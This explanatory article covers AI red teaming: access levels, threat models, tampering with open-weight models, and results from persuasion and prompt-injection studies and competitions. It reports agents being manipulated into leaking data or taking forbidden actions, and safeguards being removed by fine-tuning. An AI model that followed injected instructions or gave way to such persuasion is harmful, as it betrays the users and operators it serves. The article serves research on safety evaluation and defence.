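# White-box and black-box red teaming of AI systems and the threat models behind them

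## What red teaming, access levels and threat models are

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its owners can find and fix the failures. For AI systems, this ranges from questioning a chatbot until it gives dangerous answers to trying to break into the company servers that store the chatbot's model.

Red teamers use the terms "black-box" and "white-box", which come from software testing, to describe their tests. A black-box tester can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. A white-box tester can also examine and alter the model's internal workings. Which tests are worth running depends on the threat model, which is a statement of what could go wrong with the system, who or what would cause it, what they know and can access, what they want, and who would be hurt.

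### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran military simulations for the US government in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth where officers learned to challenge their own side's assumptions through argument, without needing to simulate an enemy.

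Computer security adopted the adversarial form of red teaming. By the 1970s, government-sponsored "tiger teams" were breaking into shared computers to find security flaws before attackers did. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency pioneered red teams for classified systems in the 1980s. A modern cyber red team imitates an adversary across a whole operation. Its members may scan a network, send deceptive emails to staff or walk into a building, and they also check whether the defenders notice.

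The term "red teaming" reached a wide AI audience in 2023. That August, at the hacker conference DEF CON, thousands of people signed up to test eight large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots, in a competition co-hosted by the White House. Entrants got the models to give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. Two months later, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) objected that "red teaming" was coming to mean little more than prompting. Prompting is more like stress-testing software than breaking into a system, and it leaves out model theft and AI systems that don't take typed language as input.

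The US government then gave the term a broad official meaning in *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and the flaws it listed included discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour and the risk of misuse. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this was much broader than the security profession's usage, since a test could qualify without concerning security or imitating an attacker. They also noted that American law protects good-faith security research in several ways, but that it was unclear whether someone who tested a model for bias would have the same protection.

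President Trump has since revoked the order containing that definition, and his replacement order, in the Federal Register (2025), told agencies to review their actions under it. A further order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government testing within 30 days of a model's public release, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. Definitions as broad as the 2023 one survive elsewhere. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes red teaming as evaluation from an attacker's point of view, but the qualities to be evaluated include fairness, privacy and transparency. An attacker's point of view doesn't fully suit that list, because a system can treat people unfairly with no attacker present.

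### The parts of a threat model

In a later post on designing red-teaming exercises, CSET gives the example of a bank that must decide which kind of thief it fears before it tests its vault. A bank worried about burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about a con man who could talk an employee into opening the vault gives the team personnel files. The equipment for one test can spoil the other, because a visitor carrying lockpicks will alarm the employee he is supposed to charm. Withstanding burglars also doesn't show that the employee would resist a con man, so a bank that runs only the wrong test gets a false sense of security.

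CSET divides a threat model for AI systems into six parts: the system, its privileges (what it can read, write or do), the people involved, the vulnerability, the downstream impacts and a potential defence. One of its examples is an office assistant, built on a language model, that can access company data and read and send e-mail. Attackers who know something about the system hide instructions in a message, the assistant follows them, and private data leaves the company. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions concealed in material it reads, against its user's interest. A defence would have the assistant ignore such instructions and flag the sender to human staff.

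In the companion example, which has no attacker, a general chatbot with some knowledge of law talks to ordinary users, who may have no legal background and no idea of the risks. The vulnerability is false legal advice. A user who relies on it in court may face a fine, and a sensible defence is for the chatbot to refuse and point to a reputable legal source. CSET argues that the threat model determines both which tests are appropriate and what counts as a failure. Here the informative test is a plain question that a worried layman would ask, because elaborate trickery would test for a different threat.

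Where there is an attacker, the description can be finer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that NIST (2025) published, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems such as image classifiers it distinguishes three goals:

- to deny other users reliable service;
- to make the system produce the outputs the attacker wants;
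- to extract restricted information, such as training data or details of the model itself.

An attacker's capabilities range from sending queries to controlling the training data, the source code or the model's parameters. Defending against an attacker who can only send queries takes quite different measures from defending against one who can rewrite the training data, even if both have the same goal.

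Harm can also come from the software itself. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that when an AI agent acts against its developers' intentions, the system is the adversary, which they compare to the insider threat in ordinary security. With CSET's office assistant, for example, a tool that tests whether outsiders can trick the assistant into leaking data will not fully represent the risk that the assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own while serving a well-meaning user.

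*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) compares the AI and cybersecurity literatures and reports that most red teaming of generative AI concentrates on adversarial attacks and jailbreaks, with limited threat modelling and inconsistent measures. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training or filters should prevent. Without a threat model, a team can still calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but readers cannot tell what kind of attacker the rate applies to or whether it matters.

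### Four kinds of access

A red team's access is what its members can see and change in the system they are testing. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists access as a design decision, separate from the choice of who is on the team. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give the most useful definitions of access levels in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, where they use them to support the argument in the title.

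The definitions use three technical terms. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while turning an input into an output. Gradients show which small changes to the input or the weights would most alter the result. The table condenses Casper and colleagues' summary of which tests each kind of access permits.

| Access | What the tester has | Tests it permits |
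|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Fixed sets of test questions; attacks written by hand; attacks developed on another model and carried over; automated search without gradients |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as output probabilities | All black-box tests; attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune | All of the above; attacks guided by gradients; direct changes to activations; study of internal mechanisms; fine-tuning |
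| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Review of the developer's methods and data; use of the source code; tests designed to complement the developer's own |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. A tester can use it to check whether a model still has an ability it no longer displays. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, which lets a tester run any white-box test through an intermediary but not copy the weights.

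Black-, grey- and white-box access form a scale, with each level including the one before. Outside-the-box access, which covers material such as training records, is separate from this scale. Testers need the records to check what went into the training data, even if they have every weight, but they cannot query the model with records alone. A developer can therefore combine any level on the scale with as much or as little outside-the-box access as it chooses. A one-page summary of the model and a full archive of training records both count, though the archive is far more useful to a tester.

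*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses these terms differently, for investigations after something has gone wrong. A grey-box investigator has the deployment logs, prompts and tool-use records, but no access to the model's internals. This investigator is typically a company that runs another firm's model. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, that company has black-box access to the model and some outside-the-box information.

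Training data causes similar confusion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include it in white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues treat it as separate, outside-the-box access. NIST applies the terms to the attacker's knowledge and reserves "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data. If a company publishes a model's weights but not its training data, someone who downloads the weights has white-box access in Casper and colleagues' sense but gray-box knowledge in NIST's. Separating training data from white-box access, as Casper and colleagues do, is more practical for describing a test, because testers often receive one without the other. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves note that an investigator may have weights but no training data, or logs but no system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model).

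### What the tester can see and what is under test

People often divide AI red teaming into "white-box" work, which covers technical examination of the model and its infrastructure, and "black-box" work, which covers conversation, persuasion and questions about fairness or harm. Infrastructure here means the servers, code, data pipelines, credentials and third-party software that a company uses to train, store and run a model.

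The division has some basis in how people work. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews in which one practitioner described red teaming as simulating hackers who look for flaws in networks and systems, while another, a risk manager, compared it to content moderation done in advance. Sinha and colleagues find a similar gap in published research, drawing on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, which no cyber paper did, but no AI paper reported scanning a system or exploiting its conventional software. These counts cover only published work, and company teams may well do more than they publish. Sinha and colleagues think the separation is a mistake in any case, because a real attacker targets the weakest part of a system, whichever discipline it belongs to. They acknowledge the opposing view that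 AI differs so much from other software that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young field.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has its own red teams, and its *Defining LLM Red Teaming* separates security red teaming from content-based red teaming. A security team tests whether attacks can compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a model or the system around it, and its members need a traditional security background. A content team tests whether manipulation can make the model produce outputs that breach a standard of behaviour, such as bigoted text, instructions for crime or promises made on the owner's behalf. Its members need help from ethics or legal specialists to judge what they find.

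NVIDIA's categories are based on the kind of harm and the expertise needed to assess it, not on access. Prompt injection can fall under security, for instance, even though the attacker may only need a way to give the model text. NVIDIA defines the content category by behaviour "under adversarial manipulation", so CSET's legal chatbot, which misleads people who are only asking for help, fits it badly. Majumdar and colleagues also divide the work by what is tested, but they separate tests of the model from scrutiny of the whole system over seven stages, from inception to retirement.

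The common split, by contrast, uses one label for both what the tester can see and what the tester is examining. The two often go together. People who look for offensive outputs usually work through a chat window, and people who study activations are usually engineers. But it is easy to find tests that don't fit the split.

Suppose a company hires an outside specialist to break into the server that holds its model's weights, and tells her only the company's name. She never converses with the model. This is a black-box test, as penetration testers have long called such exercises, because she starts with no inside information. Under the common split between white-box and black-box testing, however, it would count as white-box because her target is infrastructure.

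A tester may have an ethical question, such as whether a model that ranks job applicants treats them fairly. He could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. But Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning, so he may also use white-box access to search the model's activations for signs that sex is influencing the ranking.

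When a developer announces that a model has passed "white-box red teaming", the public learns how much of the model's inner workings the testers could see. The public also needs to know the targets and the threat model to tell whether anyone attacked the servers or looked for unfair treatment of job applicants.

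## Why the tester's access and the attacker's access are different questions

A developer can give its testers more access than any attacker will have, or less. A company that keeps a model on its own servers may let an evaluator study the weights, although its customers can only type prompts. Another company may test a model by typing prompts, then publish the weights for anyone to download and change.

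The tester's access and the attacker's access can each be black-box or white-box, which gives four combinations.

| Tester | Attacker | Example | If the test finds a failure | If the test finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Black-box | A hosted chatbot that outside evaluators test with prompts | Attackers can probably cause it too | These testers found nothing in the time they had; attackers may search for longer |
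| White-box | Black-box | A hosted chatbot that its developer also tests by fine-tuning it | The model can be harmful, but perhaps no prompt brings the harm out | Better evidence than a pass with prompts alone, but not proof |
| White-box | White-box | OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which OpenAI fine-tuned for harm before release | Attackers with similar skill and resources can cause it too | This tampering did not produce the harm; other tampering might |
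| Black-box | White-box | An open-weight model that its developer tests only with prompts | Attackers can cause it too, and probably worse | Very little about attackers who change the weights |

A failure is hardest to interpret in a white-box test of a hosted model, because the tester may have changed weights that no customer can change. Black-box tests can raise a milder version of this problem, because developers may let evaluators switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). A customer who faces those filters may be unable to repeat what the evaluator did.

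### Open-weight models tested only with prompts

Black-box testing of an open-weight model is the most dangerous combination, because the test omits the attacks that publishing the weights makes possible. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filters and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Many users lack the skill to do this, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy for everyone else.

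The developer also can't undo the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no way to recall the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

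Casper, O'Brien and colleagues also read the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests in which the developer tampered with the model. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but outsiders have no published results from them. *TamperBench* (2026) warns that evaluating only the original model can make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

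Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to modify it as a malicious downloader would. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes private fine-tuned versions made to test whether the larger model could reach the company's "High" level of dangerous capability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model on hacking exercises and, with web browsing, on tasks related to creating biological threats. The altered models still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the High level, and this result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

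That pass is some evidence of safety, because few attackers have training tools as good as OpenAI's, but it can't cover methods that people invent while the weights remain in circulation. White-box tests can also be too narrow. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two safeguards, TAR and SEAM, whose threat model assumed that attackers would use fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had not tested them against well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning, such as editing the weights directly to suppress refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

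A developer can release a model in stages and match the tests to each stage. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings. It then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Prompt tests suit the hosted stage, but publishing the weights gives attackers white-box access, so the developer needs to run tampering tests first.

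### Two uses of a white-box test

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that testers can study by changing a model's weights or activations. One is how vulnerable the model is to people who can make such changes themselves. The other is whether testers can use these changes to anticipate new attacks that use only prompts, a question that also matters for hosted models.

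Testers who want to know what people with the weights could do should imitate those people. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with published jailbreaks, skilled developers with modest hardware and public tools, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the model developer's. A fine-tuning test with public tools on modest hardware represents a skilled individual, and may badly underestimate what a government could do.

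To predict what outsiders will find with prompts, testers need a method that finds weaknesses faster than guessing, and it doesn't have to imitate what outsiders do. There are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe, so no team can try them all. Gradients would help direct the search, but they describe small, continuous changes, and text changes a whole token at a time. Activations, the model's internal numbers, do change continuously, so Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper on audits describes attacks on them as a relaxed version of the problem. The tester looks for a change to the activations that would produce the harmful behavior, without first having to find a sentence that causes it.

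Outsiders can also use white-box methods indirectly. Casper and colleagues note that attackers developed several of the most effective attacks on the hosted models GPT-4 and Claude-2 through white-box work on an open model, then transferred them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that open-weight models may help malicious actors find flaws in similar closed ones.

### What a white-box pass proves

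Let B be the set of attacks open to someone who can only send inputs, and W the set open to someone who holds the weights. A person with the weights can also type prompts, so W contains everything in B and more. Write T for the true worst harm that any attack in a set could cause, and F for the worst harm that testers have found in it. Then:

F(B) ≤ T(B) ≤ T(W)

The first step holds because testers can find only harm that exists, and may miss some of it. The second holds because extra options can't make an attacker's best option worse. White-box testers can miss harm too, so F(W) ≤ T(W). But F(W) may be higher or lower than T(B), and this is the comparison that the developer of a hosted model cares about.

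Suppose harm runs from 0 to 100, the worst that any prompt can do is 60, and the worst that anyone with the weights can do is 90. A white-box team that reaches 75 has given a cautious estimate of the danger from prompts, but a team that reaches only 45 has underestimated it. If the developer's limit is 50, the model passes the second team's test even though some prompt would cause harm of 60. A white-box pass is therefore evidence of safety against outside attackers, but its strength depends on how good the search was.

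The inequality also holds only if both attackers target the same system. Someone who downloads the model behind CSET's office assistant has the weights but not the company's mailbox, so tests of the model alone can't replace tests of the assistant.

White-box searches for attacks can be incomplete, as researchers found with image classifiers. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) says that white-box attacks should outperform black-box ones, and studies a common reason why they sometimes don't. Many white-box attacks follow the model's gradients, which can be missing, tiny or noisy. This is called gradient masking, and a developer can cause it by accident. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains that the model then looks robust because the attack fails, although a better attack would succeed. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) checks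 whether a black-box attack beats the white-box attack, which would mean the white-box attack was weak.

The difficulty is greater with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call current gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and say that expert humans, working by trial and error, routinely outperform automated attacks. A team with full access that runs only a gradient search could miss a jailbreak that a patient user finds in a chat window.

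Fine-tuning has a better record as a cautious estimate. In experiments by Che and colleagues, it drew out at least as much suppressed knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models, and on 60 of 65 against an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen. The exceptions show that F(W) can be lower than the harm prompts have already produced, so Tse and colleagues go too far when they write that tampering simulations provide "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour. What testers find by tampering is a lower bound on what tampering can do, and only past results suggest that it usually exceeds what prompts can do.

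### Failures that no prompt can reach

White-box tests can also overstate risk. Fine-tuning may put a model into a state that no prompt would produce, and a tester who alters activations directly may create patterns that no text would produce. The developer of a hosted model could then delay a useful product because of a failure that no customer could cause.

The problem is worst when the tester has no limits. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer that demanded resistance to unlimited tampering would reject every model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly argues that unconstrained attackers can typically bypass any defence, and that tests with such attackers are more suitable as sanity checks than as realistic threat models.

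Che and colleagues defend the practice by comparing it to safety engineering. Engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load. The margin covers errors in their forecasts, and forecasts of future jailbreaks are poor. A model that keeps its safeguards under moderate tampering plausibly has some margin against prompts nobody has invented yet.

This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't give developers a pass mark. A floor that holds thirty tonnes will hold ten because both loads are on the same scale. No known scale connects fine-tuning with prompting, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that the two may work through different mechanisms. Their experiments also used only versions of one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Researchers also haven't agreed how much tampering is enough. They variously measure it in training steps, tokens, computing power or effort, and a number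 that sounds demanding may represent little work. Thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues.

For a hosted model, a white-box failure is a good reason to look for a prompt that causes the same harm, and to monitor for one after release. The failure alone doesn't show that customers can cause the harm. This limitation largely doesn't apply to an open-weight model, because attackers can make the same changes the tester made.

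### Attackers who know the design

Kerckhoffs's principle, a security engineering rule named after the cryptographer who published it in 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows its design. The owner should need to protect only a key, a small secret that the owner can replace.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle to machine learning and calls it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, even if attackers have only black-box access. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) criticises tests against "oblivious" attackers, who don't know that a defence is in place. Even a black-box attacker may know which defence a company uses and lack only its exact parameters.

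The principle doesn't require every test to assume that the attacker has the weights. In a hosted model, the weights can serve as the key, while the training method, the filters and the system prompt belong to the design. Weights make a poor key, however, because they can't be replaced in minutes like a leaked password. The owner has to train another model, and whoever has the old copy can go on using it.

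### Cases between black-box and white-box

Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, training a private version of their hosted model on examples that a customer uploads. Customers never see the weights but can change them, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. In a 2023 experiment cited by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning on as few as ten examples removed safeguards from GPT-3.5. The company can screen uploads, but *TamperBench* describes training data that looks harmless enough to pass screening and still produces harmful behaviour. If a company that offers this service tests its model only with prompts, it misses attacks that change the weights, as prompt-only testing of an open-weight model does. Its testers should also attempt harmful fine-tuning through the service, with the screening switched on.

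An attacker who reads a leaked system prompt learns part of the design but none of the weights, so they still have black-box access to the model, plus some outside-the-box information. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the testers should have had the system prompt from the start, because a safeguard that works only while the prompt is secret will fail when someone publishes it.

Some models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Charnock and colleagues count seeing this text as black-box access because it is output. It can help a tester tell a refusal from a real inability. If the tester sees the full text and customers don't, both have black-box access, but the tester knows more. Anyone who publishes the results should disclose that difference.

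Developers sometimes give testers a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not had the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access too, since the tester only sends prompts. But customers can't use this version. A dangerous answer from it shows what the model can do without refusals, which is what someone with the weights would want to know. A customer might still be unable to get the same answer from the released version.

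An attacker who steals a hosted model's weights gains the same access as someone using an open-weight model, although the model itself has not changed. If the developer tested the system only with prompts, it has not tested how the model withstands tampering. It can still run those tests after the theft to learn how serious the theft is, but it can no longer add safeguards to the stolen copy.

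## Social engineering: black-box tests against a deliberate attacker

Social engineering means getting past a defence by persuading or deceiving someone, for example by calling an employee, claiming to be from the IT department and asking for a password. A social engineer attacking an AI system has only black-box access and needs an account, some time and a good command of language.

This attacker has three possible targets:

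- **The model itself.** The attacker talks to the model and tries to get a forbidden answer by claiming authority, inventing a harmless reason for the request, or building up to it over many turns.
- **The material the model reads.** The attacker uses prompt injection, planting instructions in an e-mail or web page that the model will read while it works for someone else.
- **The people around the model.** The attacker deceives staff who have special access, or uses the model to mislead the people who rely on it.

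Jailbreaks usually produce content that could harm the public, as Nasr and colleagues explain, whereas prompt injection harms particular users, who may lose private data or have files deleted.

### Persuading a model

The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups persuasion techniques under seven principles: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (other people do it) and unity (a shared identity). *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these principles work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The team, which included Cialdini, asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic.

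Each persuasive prompt had a control prompt of similar length and tone. To test authority, for example, the team claimed in the persuasive prompt that a famous AI developer had vouched for the request, and in the control they named a man who knew nothing about AI. The team ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations of two requests, seven principles and two prompt versions. Another language model then judged whether GPT-4o mini had complied.

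Persuasion raised average compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasion | Drug, control | Drug, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
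| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

Getting the model to agree to a milder request first, a technique called commitment, worked every time. But compliance with the seven control prompts, all requests for the same drug, ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. Incidental wording could evidently matter as much as persuasion, and a different set of controls would have produced a different baseline.

When the team added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell from about 39 percentage points to 28. Commitment was still the most reliable technique, but the ranking of the others changed. The experiment used only English prompts and one small model. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion helped in only half of the conversations, because in the rest the model tended to comply or refuse regardless of the wording.

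The team then ran a stricter experiment on three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports 126,000 conversations about making six regulated substances. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. It raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19.

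The smaller gain suggests that the newer models are harder to persuade, although the team also changed the requests. The researchers chose substances for which models neither always refused nor always complied, so the 35.3% baseline isn't an estimate of how often these models help people make regulated drugs. In both experiments, a language model judged compliance from the text of the answer, so the results don't establish that the chemistry would work.

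### How far the comparison with people goes

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that looked like a routine e-mail about a company restructuring. The e-mail claimed that the reader's AI assistant had permission to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. The attack worked in 50% of tests. OpenAI says that filters that scan for malicious text usually miss such messages because catching them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

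OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to fool the worker, so it caps the refunds. Similarly, if ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a separate check can block the transfer or ask the user to confirm it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and social engineering misleading. Con artists exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, and training can make people more careful. Prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from an attacker's. On this view, the comparison excuses a fault the developer ought to fix. Meincke and colleagues come close to the opposite position, calling the vulnerability they found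 "sociological, not technical".

Each side is right about some attacks. The persuasion experiments show that social cues alone can change a model's answers. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a large public competition to attack AI agents, lists successful techniques that have no close human equivalent. Competitors forged system prompts, made it appear that a new session had begun, and inserted text that imitated the model's own reasoning. An employee might believe a forged memo from the boss, but would not mistake text written by a stranger for their own thoughts.

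Attackers can also retry more easily against a model than against a person. A receptionist who gets the same suspicious call a hundred times will probably tell someone, whereas a model that starts each conversation afresh can't remember the earlier attempts. Its operator may still notice them in the logs. If one version of the message works, it may work on every copy of the model.

OpenAI's advice to limit the damage from a successful attack is sound whether the attack succeeds for social or technical reasons. It is also necessary if prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as OpenAI says (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

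### How testers search for attacks

A manual tester sends a prompt, reads the reply and tries something else. An automated test usually divides this work between an attacker model, which writes the prompts, and a judge, which decides whether the target's replies count as failures. Nasr and colleagues describe both kinds of testing as a loop of proposing attacks, scoring them, selecting the most promising, and updating the method for the next round.

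OpenAI built an automated attacker to test the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on a user's behalf. The company trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. According to The Decoder, the attacker sends a candidate injection to a simulator and gets back a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Outside attackers wouldn't see that record, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them. In one attack it found, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office message, and the agent reads a malicious e-mail in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

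The judge can distort the results. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) automated a multi-turn attack in which the user hides a harmful aim behind a stated wish to prevent harm. All nine recent models tested were vulnerable to some degree. The judge was 92% accurate, and a judge with that accuracy can greatly exaggerate a low success rate. Suppose it misjudges 8% of successful attacks and 8% of failed ones. If 1% of attacks succeed, it will report a success rate of about 9%, because most of the attacks it counts as successes will have failed.

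A program can check some outcomes, such as whether an agent sent a particular e-mail, more reliably than it can judge whether an answer is harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, partly because attackers can fool judge models too.

Testers also need to repeat their attempts, since a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible. It also recommends prompts that suit the application, such as banking questions for a banking chatbot.

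### What competitions have found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. The agents had rules to follow and simulated tools, and the organisers hid the models' names. Competitors made about 1.8 million attempts and got agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of target behaviour the organisers had chosen.

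Direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect prompt injections in 27.1%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as changing file permissions across a system, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the two kinds of attack had different scenarios and competitors chose where to spend their time. Even so, a team that tests an agent only by chatting with it may miss the easier kind of attack.

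*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Gray Swan competition, held with several AI companies and British and American government institutes. In 41 scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models acting as agents, which used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as part of an e-mail or a code comment. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

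The attackers knew more than most real ones would, since they could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The extra knowledge does make an attack easier, but it doesn't make the results an upper bound, because the rates average over competitors of very different skill and an expert with the same knowledge could do better. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning for most of the models, so the products customers use may behave differently.

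The models in this round date from 2025. Gray Swan has since held rounds with newer models, the latest in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### One attempt and many attempts

An attack success rate depends on what the testers count as an attempt. In the later competition, people could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 of the submissions succeeded, a rate of 3.2% per try or 12.8% per submission. The 2025 competition reported a rate of 12.7% per session, but its 62,000 successes were about 3.4% of its 1.8 million attempts. Anyone who compared that 12.7% with the later competition's 3.2% would see a large improvement in security that may not exist.

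A low rate per attempt can also hide a high risk from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest rates that Dziemian and colleagues report.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
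| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 8.5% | 59% | More than 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts, while one attempting a task the model never gets wrong will do worse. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so competitors showed no sign of running out of attacks.

Gray Swan and AISI also directly measured the effect of more attempts. They replayed 4,700 successful attacks from the 2025 competition against 19 models, some of which had not taken part. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one query per behaviour, and most did so on nearly all of them with ten. The results therefore represent an attacker with a good collection of proven methods, which is a reasonable assumption when people share jailbreaks online.

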